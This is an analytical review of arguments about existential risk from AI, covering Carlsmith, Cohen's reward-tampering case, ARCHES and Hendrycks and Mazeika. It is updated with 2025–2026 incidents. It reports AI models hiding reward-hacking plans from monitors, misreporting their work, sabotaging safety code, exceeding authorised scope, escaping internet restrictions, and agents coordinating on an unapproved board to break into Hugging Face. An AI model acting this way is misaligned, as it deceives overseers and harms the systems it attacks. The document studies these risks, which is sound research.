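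Carlsmith accepts the last point, calls his figure a lower bound and suggests adding a percentage point or two. To check for the other biases, he restates the argument with three premises, to which he assigns probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again in terms of the chance that humanity will be fine. He gets about the same answer each time. He admits this is a weak check, because he was used to thinking in six steps and had tried to keep the numbers consistent. His better reply is that a short argument may hide how many separate things have to go wrong, and that bias in one estimation method doesn't show that another is better.

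The replies to Carlsmith suggest that the number of stages matters less than it seems. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley, used the three-premise version in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He put the premises at 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%, about fifteen times Carlsmith's estimate for the same three steps. Rohin Shah went through the full argument in the Alignment Newsletter and got 3%, which he later raised to about 4%.

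Soares expects danger to arrive abruptly, when an AI system becomes able to design something like self-copying nanomachines. He argues that a system that gets 90% of the way through such a design doesn't get 90% of the power. Carlsmith replies that most technologies improve gradually, as aeroplanes did after first flying a few hundred feet. He also thinks it is harder to explain how a sudden conquest would happen without nanotechnology, engineered diseases or unlimited hacking. Soares would give much better odds if such AI arrived after 2070.

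A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI* objected that a 5% risk means 95% confidence that no such disaster will happen by 2070, which is "an awful lot of confidence". Stating the figure this way is a useful check, but it doesn't establish the right figure. Most specific disasters that people have imagined never happened, and Carlsmith says he tried to allow for this.

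### An agent that takes over its own reward

Cohen and colleagues argue that the rewards themselves leave the goal unclear, so their argument doesn't depend on a model picking up a bad goal by accident.

Suppose a manager inspects an office each evening and types in a score for the robot that cleaned it. The robot could conclude that a clean office earns reward, or that the typed number does. Every evening's evidence fits both ideas. If the robot ever reaches the keypad, it can try typing the number itself, and from then on the second idea pays better. Cohen and colleagues argue for this outcome, and for its danger, from six assumptions. In plain words:

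1. A sufficiently advanced agent is at least as good as a person at forming hypotheses about how its surroundings work.
2. It understands what it could gain or lose by learning more, and acts rationally on that.
3. It has no strong built-in preference for the hypothesis that people would like it to hold.
4. Testing the hypotheses against each other costs it little.
5. With enough kinds of action open to it, it can probably achieve anything that nobody could show to be impossible.
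6. If it's possible to win a contest against people, it will probably win.

The first four assumptions lead the agent to interfere with its reward. The last two make the interference fatal, because the agent must then stop anyone from taking away its control of the reward, and it can always use more energy to protect itself. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* summarises the conclusion as an agent that outcompetes people for energy and leaves none for growing food.

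Critics have mostly attacked how the argument applies the first assumption. They say that an agent won't form theories about the origin of its reward because it won't be trying to get reward. On this view, reward shapes a system during training but need not become its goal. A program rewarded for winning at chess may simply try to win.

Cohen concedes the chess case in *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, but then considers an agent that faces one unfamiliar video game after another and plays each fifty times. To do well, it has to treat the score as evidence of what counts as success and then pursue whatever raises it. He argues that an agent that has found this strategy useful in new games would discover that it works elsewhere too. The critics also note that people don't spend their lives chasing the brain's reward signal. Cohen answers that people have inborn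 instincts that probably steer them away from it, which a purely reward-trained machine would lack.

The video game example shows that a capable agent must sometimes use reward as information, but not that the agent would prefer a high number to the success it stands for. Someone who learns a game by watching the score doesn't usually want to open the machine and change the score. Ngo and colleagues treat fixation on feedback as one of several possible results of training, which fits the evidence better than Cohen's certainty that the objection fails. Cohen does allow exceptions, including agents that plan only for the short term and agents trained to stay close to an imitation of human behaviour.

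His estimate of at least 39% comes from a method almost the reverse of Carlsmith's. He lists ways in which humanity might survive and adds up their probabilities:

- Governments ban such agents everywhere that matters and enforce the ban (20%).
- One group, or a few together, stops everyone else, by surveillance or force if necessary (28%).
- Fewer than ten people, companies or AI systems run such agents carelessly (3%).
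- At least one of the six assumptions fails for every dangerous agent that careless people build (10%).

These routes to survival total 61%, and Cohen counts everything else as catastrophe. Any route to survival he forgot therefore makes the risk look higher, while any route to disaster Carlsmith forgot makes it look lower. Cohen says each figure is deliberately optimistic, but that doesn't account for any routes he left out. The two totals also estimate different things. Cohen's has no deadline and assumes that developers deploy human-level AI by 2070. The same assumption would raise Carlsmith's figure.

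### Eight speculative hazards

The list in *X-Risk Analysis* is broader. Hendrycks and Mazeika name eight "speculative hazards and failure modes" that could contribute to existential risk:

- **Weaponisation:** people turn AI to destructive uses, such as air combat or the design of chemical weapons.
- **Enfeeblement:** people hand over so many tasks that they can no longer govern themselves, a worry that ARCHES shares.
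- **Eroded epistemics:** misinformation and manipulative AI make humanity less rational.
- **Proxy misspecification:** a powerful system pursues a faulty measure of what people want.
- **Value lock-in:** technology makes one group's values, or a bad social arrangement, permanent.
- **Emergent functionality:** abilities or goals that nobody expected appear as models improve.
- **Deception:** models mislead people because it pays, and get better at it as they get smarter.
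- **Power-seeking:** agents gather power because it helps with many goals, which makes them harder to control.

The single-digit estimates that Hendrycks and Mazeika quote are for existential risk from AI as a whole over the next century, not for any one of these hazards. The main text gives each hazard only a few lines. The list is mainly meant to help researchers say which danger their work addresses, and a hazard can be worth studying for that purpose even if it never threatens everyone. Small-scale examples of proxy misspecification and deception already existed in 2022. Value lock-in is much harder to study in a laboratory because it concerns what whole societies do over generations.

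### The predictions against evidence from 2025 and 2026

Reward hacking now occurs in the training of commercial models as well as in toy experiments. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). On programming tasks, the model found ways to pass the automatic tests without doing the work, and it often wrote down its plan to cheat. When the researchers penalised such plans, the model sometimes kept cheating but stopped writing them down. Ngo and colleagues had warned that punishing visible misbehaviour could have this effect.

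The step from cheating to wider bad behaviour also has some support. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic gave a model documents describing ways to cheat, then trained it on real programming tasks where those methods worked. Once it had learned to cheat, it also misbehaved in unrelated tests, and in 12% of trials it tried to sabotage code meant for safety research. Simply telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable there prevented most of this spread. The experiment shows that cheating can lead to wider misbehaviour, though the researchers had helped the model learn to cheat.

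OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but announced on 28 September that it would not, because internal tests had found the model below the company's safety standards. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that it behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, also reports the decision, citing the *New York Times*.

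Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model had done worse than the previous one on two safety evaluations. The newspaper did not name the evaluations, as The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes, so outsiders can't judge how large the difference was.

The model's improvement on what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete, suggests a fairly ordinary explanation. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model sometimes used outside tools or services when this could be unsafe, and that Jain described a difficult balance between keeping an agent within its limits and letting it push through obstacles. Training that rewards finished work may also reward ignoring a limit, or reporting that the work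 is finished when it isn't. In 2022 Ngo had listed looking productive, rather than being productive, among the goals that training might reinforce. OpenAI was still investigating the cause.

In its tests of Astra, OpenAI observed inaccurate reports and actions outside the permitted scope. Ngo and colleagues had also predicted that a model might behave well in training to protect a long-term goal. The public accounts of Astra give no sign of such a goal, and a model pursuing one should have tried to pass the tests that Astra did badly on. But this is only weak evidence that deceptive alignment is rare, because a model that deceived its testers successfully would have passed and gone on sale.

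Evidence on power-seeking is harder to interpret. When OpenAI agents broke into the company Hugging Face's systems during a security test in July 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, judged that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scorer worked. Cohen and colleagues predicted a similar interest in the source of reward, but learning how a scorer works is much less than seizing permanent control of it. In September OpenAI also halted training of its most powerful models after an agent found a gap in its internet restrictions. The company calls Astra a separate case, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted*. Agents in these cases gained access that nobody had given them, apparently to finish a task. None of the cases involved damage near the trillion dollars in Carlsmith's fourth premise, or an attempt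 to keep power after the task ended.

The Astra decision also bears on Carlsmith's third premise. He expected that tests would often expose a badly behaved system before release and that companies would have reasons to hold it back. OpenAI did hold this one back. He worried more that less careful developers might release such a system anyway and pressure the others to follow.

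## The request to study many people and many AI systems together

Carlsmith worried that careless developers will put pressure on careful ones. Testing one company's model can't settle this, because it concerns how companies affect one another. ARCHES asked researchers to work directly on problems of this kind. Critch and Krueger wrote that much of the technical research on catastrophic risk had dealt mainly with getting one AI system to do what one person wants. They considered this a necessary first step, since more complicated arrangements are unlikely to go well if the simplest one fails. But they expected that success would quickly fill the world with AI systems serving different people, and they wanted researchers to prepare for that.

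### Four classes of delegation

ARCHES treats the use of AI as delegation, in which people want something done and hand responsibility for it to one or more AI systems. It divides delegation into four classes, giving the number of people first:

- **Single/single:** one person and one system, such as a householder with a cleaning robot.
- **Single/multi:** one person and several systems, such as a company with a fleet of delivery drones.
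- **Multi/single:** several people and one system, such as a committee overseeing a program that runs a power grid.
- **Multi/multi:** several of each, such as a motorway full of self-driving cars and their passengers.

A company or ministry can count as one person if it is organised well enough to act like one, though Critch and Krueger leave open how to tell when it is. Programs count as separate systems if they run on separate physical or virtual machines, with much less communication between the machines than within each one.

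People need three abilities to delegate well in any of these classes. Critch and Krueger illustrate them with a chief executive, Alice, and her employee, Bob. Alice needs to understand how Bob works and what he will do (comprehension). She has to convey what she wants from him (instruction). If he ignores or badly misreads her instructions, she needs to be able to stop him, for example by cancelling his access to the building (control). ARCHES counts pulling a machine's plug as control, though it could be called a kind of instruction, because it overrides every other instruction.

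Crossing the four classes with the three abilities gives a map with twelve cells, over which the twenty-nine research directions are spread unevenly.

| Class | Comprehension | Instruction | Control | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single/single | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Single/multi | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| Multi/single | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Multi/multi | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Single/single is the largest class, even though ARCHES warns against concentrating on it. The other three classes together hold 17 of the 29 directions, and this count slightly understates them because a direction that would help in several classes appears only in the earliest one. Work on making an AI system's reasoning visible, for example, counts as single/single, although a committee would benefit from it too. The shortage of multi/multi directions is harder to explain this way. Critch and Krueger thought these problems would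 matter a great deal, but in 2020 they had few concrete projects to offer.

### The multiplicity thesis

Critch and Krueger base their case for looking beyond single/single on what they call the multiplicity thesis. They argue that soon after someone finds a way for one person or institution to delegate effectively to a powerful AI system, others will have incentives to share control of the system, to replicate its abilities, or both. Outsiders will want a say in a system that could affect them so much. The creators may disagree about how to use it, especially if they hadn't been confident that it would work. They can also earn money by selling copies, and rival research groups that see what it can do will try to build their own.

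The thesis concerns incentives, which a government or a very secretive developer might still restrain. Its commercial part has held up so far. By 2026 several companies sold models of broadly similar ability, and others let anyone download theirs.

In *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, a 2020 Future of Life Institute podcast interview, Critch argued that multi/multi solutions, meaning those for many people and many AI systems, were urgent. He reasoned that a company can't sell a powerful system that doesn't do what its customers want, but once researchers solve that problem, the system enters the economy and the time for preparing multi/multi solutions has run out. Alignment researchers had long made the same complaint about people who worked only on making AI more capable.

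Critch's example was a company such as Microsoft paying OpenAI to summarise thousands of customer emails. If wrong summaries lead Microsoft's programmers to fix the wrong things, the customers, Microsoft and OpenAI share responsibility. Critch expected industry to solve some problems like this, but in ways designed to make a profit rather than to prevent extinction.

Some people draw the opposite conclusion from the multiplicity thesis and want the first powerful system to prevent anyone from building another. Critch accepted the logic but called the plan politically "crazy", because it would alienate the people whose cooperation he wanted. He would worry if ten laboratories were each planning a safe takeover of the world, since one of them might wrongly think it had succeeded, but not if they were all looking for principles that all AI could follow.

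Critch and Krueger describe three views of how much preparation the thesis calls for. The optimistic view is that people will cope by non-technical means, as they did with the ozone treaty. The engineers who maintain the internet's basic protocols have also coordinated successfully for decades through a body with no formal hierarchy.

The pessimistic view is that technology can advance faster than people learn to manage it. Armies entered the First World War with machine guns but without tactics suited to them, and in the Flash Crash competing trading programs interacted in ways their owners had not foreseen. ARCHES adds a thought experiment in which, ten years from now, half of all people can think a thousand times faster. Science and diplomacy might advance quickly, but polluting industries might speed up the most, and the upheaval might tempt people to seize power.

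Critch and Krueger take the precautionary view that people should work out the technical problems of multi/multi delegation before the world becomes unstable enough to need the solutions. They present this as a value judgement, not a prediction. It is hard to object to, but it gives a researcher with one career no way to choose between this work and the single/single problems that also remain unsolved. The historical examples don't settle the choice either. The ozone treaty came soon enough, but the same pace might be far too slow for software that its makers can copy in minutes.

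### Shutdown and handoff

Direction 9 in ARCHES, "generalizable shutdown and handoff methods", is one example of the research the paper proposed. Critch and Krueger observed that nearly every program has an off switch designed specifically for it, but they found little work on methods that would carry over to other systems.

When people shut down a system, they usually want a handoff, in which the system passes control to a person or another machine that can take over safely. One could also define shutdown as the point when a system stops controlling its surroundings, but stopping this way would be disastrous for an aircraft in flight. Firms have the same difficulty handing over control safely when an employee with essential duties falls ill, as do governments with companies that are too big to fail.

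Better handoffs would help people regain control after misjudging how powerful or safe a system was. Society may not be able to rehearse the most dangerous cases in a laboratory, so people need a method they already know will work under new conditions. Training people to take over might also give them paid work and keep their minds active, which would reduce economic displacement and enfeeblement.

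Existing work covered parts of the problem. Robotics researchers had found that a robot hands over an object with better timing if it uses humanlike gaze cues, and others had studied drivers taking over from automated cars. The most general attempt was Electric Elves, a system that a group at the University of Southern California used for six months to schedule meetings, order meals and find speakers. It used a mathematical model to choose when to leave a decision to a person. The model took into account how good each party's decision was likely to be, the chance of getting a reply in time, the harm from waiting and the disruption from changing plans.

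Critch and Krueger propose testing whether a system ends up in a state from which a human controller can proceed safely. Early experiments could use other AI systems in place of the human. The main side effect they fear is false confidence, since a method that works for one driver may fail in air traffic control, where several people receive control at once and must coordinate. Powering down a machine also achieves little if the system on it has already copied itself elsewhere.

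Shutting down many AI systems at once may be unsafe even if each could be shut down safely on its own. A hospital can manage when one doctor takes a sick day, but not when they all do. Shutting down only some of the systems may be even worse. Taking off is normally safe for a pilot, for example, but extremely dangerous if the air traffic controllers are on strike. Critch and Krueger describe these problems under single/multi control and leave others to find research directions, which is why the table shows a zero. The closest work they found was on computer networks. Most of it was in patents, which contain less explanation than research papers, and it concerned components that follow fixed rather than learned rules.

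### Sharing the controls

Direction 25, "shareable execution control", would give several parties control over how one system runs. Suppose the Alpha Institute fears that the Beta Institute will take reckless risks with a new AI technology. Alpha might let Beta control part of Alpha's use of the technology in exchange for similar control over Beta's. Both would then have less reason to race, and neither could as easily take a risk that only it thought worthwhile.

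The simplest form of shared control is a program that runs only after several people have entered their passwords. Secure multi-party computation, a branch of cryptography, is more flexible and lets people compute something together without showing each other their data. Parties who don't want to depend on cryptography alone could divide a trained system into pieces and each keep one. Critch and Krueger cite a 2018 method for this by Miljan Martic and colleagues. Federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model, is less useful here because it gives none of them the power to stop the whole system.

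Somebody also has to decide how many parties must agree to a shutdown. Critch and Krueger think that some systems should require unanimity and that others should stop at any one party's request. If any one party can stop a system shared by ten, and each has an independent 1% chance of doing so on a given day, the system will stop on nearly one day in ten (1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%). The parties may soon decide that it isn't worth sharing. If all ten must agree, the most reckless of them can keep it running.

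A party that can switch off something society depends on can also use the switch as a threat. Critch and Krueger would therefore give such power only to secure and trustworthy institutions, and would want it to be revocable. They also see this risk as a reason not to build systems whose sudden shutdown would hurt many people. Companies that control one another's products could also collude against everyone else, which makes competition law a further obstacle that ARCHES acknowledges but does not resolve.

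### Roles from which nobody wants to remove people

Direction 29, "human-compatible equilibria", is about economic roles in which there is little or no incentive to replace a person with an AI system. In its example, a business owner writes a blog to attract customers. Her competitors hire firms that tailor web pages to search engines, so she hires one too, first for the layout, then for the headlines and finally for the writing. Each step makes sense given what her competitors are doing, but together the steps remove her from the job of writing the blog. People may lose their roles in this way because they are slower than software, make worse decisions, or are trusted less, since nobody can inspect a person's mind as they could inspect a program.

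Critch and Krueger want to use game theory to study many people and many AI systems together. In a Nash equilibrium, the standard concept, no player gains by changing strategy alone. Moshe Tennenholtz defined program equilibrium in 2004 for games in which each player submits a program to play for her and the programs can read each other. The programs are in equilibrium if no player would want to replace hers after seeing her opponent's. Each program is a whole decision-maker, so deciding whether to replace one is closer to an employer deciding whether to replace a worker with a machine.

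Programs that can read each other's code can cooperate where ordinary players would not. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both cooperated. Critch used a generalised form of Löb's theorem in 2019 to show that two programs can cooperate if each is written to do so when it can prove that the other will. This works even though the rule seems circular and programs that tried to simulate each other might never finish.

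Under that theorem, roughly, you can prove a statement if you can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true". Let the statement be that both programs cooperate. If it were provable, each program would find a proof that the other cooperates and would therefore cooperate, making the statement true. The statement is therefore provable by the theorem, and both programs cooperate.

People have no source code to show, so the definition of a human-compatible equilibrium uses a program P that models how a person H makes decisions. P and an AI system Q must be in program equilibrium, and P's play against Q must be an excellent predictor of H's. Critch and Krueger hope that an AI economy could use such models to judge whether people are trustworthy, instead of excluding them because nobody can prove that they are.

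The definition seems to leave a gap, because it rules out a gain from replacing P with another program but not from replacing H with P. If P predicts the person that well, an employer could use P instead and get the same results, probably faster. The one clear exception in ARCHES is a game that rewards players only for being human, which Critch and Krueger call trivial. They also warn that progress on equilibria could help AI systems deal stably with one another while dealing badly with people. This direction needs detailed models of human thinking, which could be used to manipulate the people they describe.

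### How Critch rated existing research

Almost six months after ARCHES, Critch (2020) scored ten established research areas in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*. He wrote the post for students and researchers thinking of changing fields, and he called the scores, which are out of ten, entirely subjective. "Helpfulness" is his estimate of how much contributions to an area help existential safety, and the last column is a forecast.

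| Area | What it studies | Helpfulness | Neglect in 2020 | Neglect in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Holding people and institutions responsible for what AI does | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Interpretability | Making a system's reasoning understandable | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Computational social choice | Algorithms for group decisions | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Fairness | Making a system's decisions fair | 6 | 3 | 2 |
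| Human-robot interaction | How people and machines work together | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Side-effect minimisation | Avoiding unintended effects of a task | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Agent foundations | The theory of agents and their decisions | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | Training several programs that interact | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Out-of-distribution robustness | Coping with conditions unlike those in training | 1 | 3 | 1 |
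| Preference learning | Learning what people want | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Companies would pay for the areas at the bottom anyway, because learning what customers want and making products reliable both help them sell AI. Critch thinks progress in these areas mostly brings powerful systems to market sooner, which leaves less time for treaties on their use.

The areas at the top help with what Critch calls governance demands, meaning social and political pressure on AI to meet some standard. A company can dismiss a demand as impossible if the technique for meeting it is ten years away, but less easily once researchers have published one. Critch wanted computer scientists to anticipate the demands of the next 10 to 30 years and start on solutions. His plainest case was accountability. Hardly any public rules covered what a technology company might build in its own laboratory, whereas a drug company that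 wants to create viruses must get authorisation, follow standard safety procedures and accept outside audits.

The scores rise more with the number of people a research area considers than with the number of AI systems. Multi-agent reinforcement learning scores only 2 because it usually leaves people out, and Critch thought companies would mainly use it to deploy fleets of fast-moving machines. Interpretability shares the top score, even though it is a single/single subject, because Critch argued that institutions will find it easier to cooperate if they can see into each other's AI.

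Critch also calculated how sure people must be of each operation when there are many. Suppose people carry out some operation with AI a million times, and any one of those operations could lead to a disaster such as extinction. To be just 55% sure that none will, they must be about 99.99994% sure on average that each one is safe, because 0.9999994 multiplied by itself a million times is about 0.55. That confidence is easier to reach when the operations involve copies of the same model, since copies share their faults and a thousand safe runs are evidence about the next thousand. But Critch pointed out that this evidence weakens if conditions change along the way.

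His forecast that preference learning would take off in the 2020s has already come true. He said it felt like 2011, when a presentation by the researcher Andrew Ng persuaded him that deep learning was about to take off. Within two years of his forecast, OpenAI had used RLHF, a form of preference learning, to train ChatGPT. This supports his claim that companies didn't need existential safety researchers to advance the area, but it doesn't show that the researchers who worked on it made the world less safe.

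### Objections to the ratings

In the comments, Paul Christiano, who had helped develop RLHF, challenged the low scores. He thought Critch was assuming that companies release a product once its reliability reaches a fixed level, so that better research changes only the release date. If companies instead release a product when its reliability and speed together reach some total, he argued, making reliability easier to achieve would lead to slower, more reliable products. Critch replied that reliability matters so much in real decisions that treating it as the only factor is roughly correct. Neither offered data on how companies decide when to release products.

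Christiano also defended alignment research more directly, arguing that if developers can better control what their systems are trying to do, they reduce the risk of a very capable system doing something nobody wants. He expected existing institutions to handle much of the remaining risk, since firms and governments could use aligned AI, and AI systems could represent people in markets and democracies. Where those institutions fell short, he preferred to improve them directly, and he doubted that computer scientists were the best people to do it.

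Critch replied that giving everyone a more powerful assistant doesn't automatically make society healthier and may hasten its destruction. He wanted systems that fit into society from the start because outsiders can see what they do and whether they are fair, since people would otherwise fight over those questions. He thought an existential failure was most likely to come from problems other than a system's misalignment with its users or creators. Christiano had suspected that most of the disagreement came from different estimates of how large various risks were, and this exchange supports his view.

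Daniel Filan, who had given editorial feedback on ARCHES, raised a different objection. He thought that many demands for governance are unjust or useless, and that the post treated them as good by default. Established companies, for example, sometimes capture their regulator and get rules that are lenient to them and strict towards newcomers. Critch had praised the European Union's data protection law for giving humanity a bargaining position, at least in Europe, and Filan answered that the Union and the people of Europe are not the same thing. He agreed that outsiders should have more say over AI companies, because almost everyone wants humanity to survive and outsiders may judge a company's technology with less bias. His objection matters for the research programme because research that makes bad demands easier to meet also helps people impose them.

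### What became of the request

Researchers in a field called cooperative AI have taken up much of what ARCHES asked for. In December 2020 Allan Dafoe and colleagues, several of them at the AI company DeepMind, published *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, on how AI could help people and machines cooperate. It groups the necessary abilities under understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that started in 2021 with a $15 million donation, has since funded research in the field.

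It is hard to tell how much of this ARCHES caused. Dafoe had given feedback on it, so he knew its ideas. But his paper came out only seven months later, and Critch himself noted that research on training several agents together had already grown a lot in the previous five years.

The companies building the most powerful models took less interest. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), Oscar Delaney, Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy reviewed the safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They listed multi-agent safety among the areas with few or no papers, and did not expect the companies to gain much more incentive to work on it. This agrees with Critch's earlier comments on commercial incentives, although a survey of publications would miss work that the companies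 didn't publish.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), by Lewis Hammond and many co-authors, distinguishes three ways for groups of AI agents to fail. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to act together. In conflict, agents with different goals harm each other or bystanders. In collusion, agents cooperate when people need them not to. By then researchers could study agents built on language models, which hardly existed when Critch and Krueger were writing.

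### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a test cooperated in a way that their developer had not intended and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The test involved about 1,200 agents, according to METR's report of 26 August. They were supposed to work in isolation, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that nobody had approved. About 700 of them joined the attack.

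ARCHES would call this a single/multi case, with one company and many systems. Critch and Krueger had warned that systems serving one owner might coordinate unexpectedly well and so be more powerful than anyone had recognised. They had no research direction to suggest for control in cases like this.

The incident only partly tests the multiplicity thesis. ARCHES predicts that buyers, rivals and quarrelling partners will turn one system into many, but here the developer ran the many agents itself, before anyone had bought or stolen the system. This change can evidently happen even sooner than ARCHES supposed.

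Someone who shares Christiano's view could reply that the fault was still a single/single one, because no joint attack would have happened if each agent had kept to its permitted task. That is true, but testing an agent alone may not reveal what it will do after reading hundreds of messages from others. We can't tell from the numbers of agents and messages how the same agents would have behaved without the board, or why about 500 of them stayed out of the attack. Running the same test with and without a shared board would be a better way to find out.

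## The request to borrow methods from safety engineering

Engineers who run aircraft and chemical plants have long dealt with accidents in which each part works roughly as it should but the system still fails. Hendrycks and Mazeika thought AI researchers could learn from them. They complained that most writing on existential risk relied on improvised hazard analysis, although other industries had spent decades working out how to run dangerous systems safely. Because its readers had never needed those methods, much of *X-Risk Analysis* is an introduction to them.

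### The risk equation

A hazard is a source of danger with the potential to harm. Hendrycks and Mazeika split the risk from any one hazard into three parts:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

"Hazard" here means how severe and how common the danger is. Exposure is how much people or property come into contact with it, and vulnerability is how easily it damages them. A chemical company can reduce the risk from leaks by using less dangerous chemicals (hazard), building its plant far from towns (exposure) or giving workers protective clothing (vulnerability).

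Hendrycks and Mazeika don't expect anyone to put numbers into the equation. They call it notional and say that the multiplication sign only indicates that the parts interact. They use it mainly to sort AI safety research into the four areas that Hendrycks and his co-authors had set out in 2021:

- Robustness reduces vulnerability to attacks and unusual situations.
- Monitoring reduces exposure by detecting misuse, hidden functions or unexpected goals.
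- Alignment reduces the hazard itself, for instance by making a model less inclined to lie or seek power.
- Systemic safety works on the model's surroundings and can reduce all three.

The equation fits imperfectly in places. For example, a monitor that detects strange behaviour reduces exposure only if somebody acts on the warning in time. But the equation is a reminder that researchers can reduce risk without making the model itself better behaved, and that this work still helps if alignment fails.

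A longer version of the equation divides the result by people's ability to cope with an accident or recover from it. Hendrycks and Mazeika point out that this ability may be zero if we lose control of a powerful AI system, and conclude that the risk of a permanent catastrophe is limitless. Taken literally, this would make every possible cause of extinction infinitely risky, whether its chance is one in ten or one in a billion, so it wouldn't help a researcher choose between problems. Their argument is still a good reason to put more effort into prevention, because people can't count on recovering afterwards. People can also gradually lose the ability to cope, as in Critch's Production Web story.

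### Nines of reliability

Engineers often describe reliability by counting nines. If something succeeds with probability p, it has k nines of reliability, where

k = −log₁₀(1 − p)

A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, and one that works 99.99% of the time has four. The number can be fractional, so a system that works 95% of the time has about 1.3 nines.

For most products there is a level of reliability beyond which the remaining risk is acceptable. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that existential risks have no such level, because a permanent failure can't be allowed to happen even once. Each extra nine makes catastrophe ten times less likely and so makes civilisation last ten times as long on average. They conclude that extra nines do not suffer from steeply diminishing returns. For simplicity they assume that catastrophe strikes at random and at a constant rate, which gives these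 figures:

| Nines | Yearly chance of catastrophe | Average survival | Chance of surviving a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10 years | about 0% |
| 2 | 1% | 100 years | 37% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1,000 years | 90% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 10,000 years | 99% |

Average survival time is one divided by the yearly chance of catastrophe. The last column shows the chance of surviving a century, which is the chance of surviving one year raised to the 100th power. The conclusion holds for average survival time, which grows tenfold with each added nine, but not for the chance of surviving a century. The third nine raises that chance by more than 50 percentage points, the fourth by about 9, and a fifth would raise it by less than 1.

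Someone who cares equally about people now and in the distant future has a reason to prefer average survival. But the 10,000-year figure assumes that the yearly risk stays the same for thousands of years. If most of the danger falls in the few decades when people are learning to build and govern powerful AI, the chance of getting through those decades matters more, and returns diminish. Further reductions in risk may still be worthwhile, because with about eight billion people alive, taking one percentage point off the chance of extinction saves 80 million lives on average.

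The argument also omits how much effort each nine of reliability takes and how anyone could confirm it had been reached. To be 95% confident that something fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, a tester needs about 3,000 attempts without a failure, and each further nine requires ten times as many. Such testing is feasible for a filter that blocks requests for help with weapons, but not for the survival of civilisation.

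### Design principles

Hendrycks and Mazeika list design principles that recur across dangerous industries:

- **Redundancy:** similar components back one another up.
- **Defence in depth:** several layers of defence, so that one can stop what another misses.
- **Transparency:** people can understand what the system is doing.
- **Least privilege:** an agent gets only the permissions and power that its task requires.
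- **Loose coupling:** the parts depend on one another loosely enough that a failure spreads slowly and people have time to react.
- **Separation of duties:** no single agent can control or misuse the whole system.
- **Fail-safes:** when the system fails, it does so gracefully.

Defence in depth can add nines of reliability, such as going from 90% to 99.9%, without improving any single defence. If three defences each miss one attack in ten, and they fail independently, only one attack in a thousand gets past all three. But if the attacks that beat one defence also beat the other two, one in ten still gets through.

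OpenAI applied several of these principles after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company strengthened the isolation of untrusted code, reduced standing privileges and removed shared services that might be vulnerable. Classifiers now inspect the model's internal activity as it writes and pass anything worrying to automated investigators. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described four layers of protection and a policy of training its most capable models without live internet access. The company had concluded that it shouldn't rely on sandboxing (confining a program to a closed-off environment) alone.

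OpenAI also expects AI models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. The company could then check far more activity than people could, but models it trains in similar ways may miss the same problems. If so, the layers would fail together more often than multiplying their individual failure rates suggests.

### The case against a single root cause

Older methods of accident analysis look for a root cause that sets off a chain of events ending in failure. Hendrycks and Mazeika object that a single chain leaves out most of the feedback loops, interacting causes and small changes with large effects that are common in modern systems. They prefer to ask how various factors contributed. For the same reason, they say a researcher shouldn't have to show that a project fixes one particular failure, since it may make many failures less likely by changing the conditions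 that produce them.

They call these conditions systemic factors. One is safety culture, meaning how the people who build a system regard safety. They cite the view that this is the most important thing to fix. Other factors include what safety features cost, how much staff and computing power a safety team gets, whether a field rewards safety work, how wise its leaders are, what the rules require, and how strongly competition pushes people to skimp on safety.

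Another factor is alarm fatigue, in which operators see so many warnings that they start to ignore them. OpenAI's new monitoring could cause this. According to Help Net Security, staff who receive an alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary have 30 minutes to establish that it is false. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity. Each false alarm takes time away from research, so a team with a deadline has a reason to assume that the next alert is false too.

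Hendrycks and Mazeika don't fully address a weakness in the argument for indirect benefits. If a project can count as safety work because it improves culture or incentives, it is hard to say which projects don't count. A team that builds a more profitable model could argue that the profits will pay for a bigger safety team. Machine learning researchers in 2022 had little to check such claims against, whereas an engineer at a chemical plant can use accident statistics from many similar plants.

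### Influencing systems that do not exist yet

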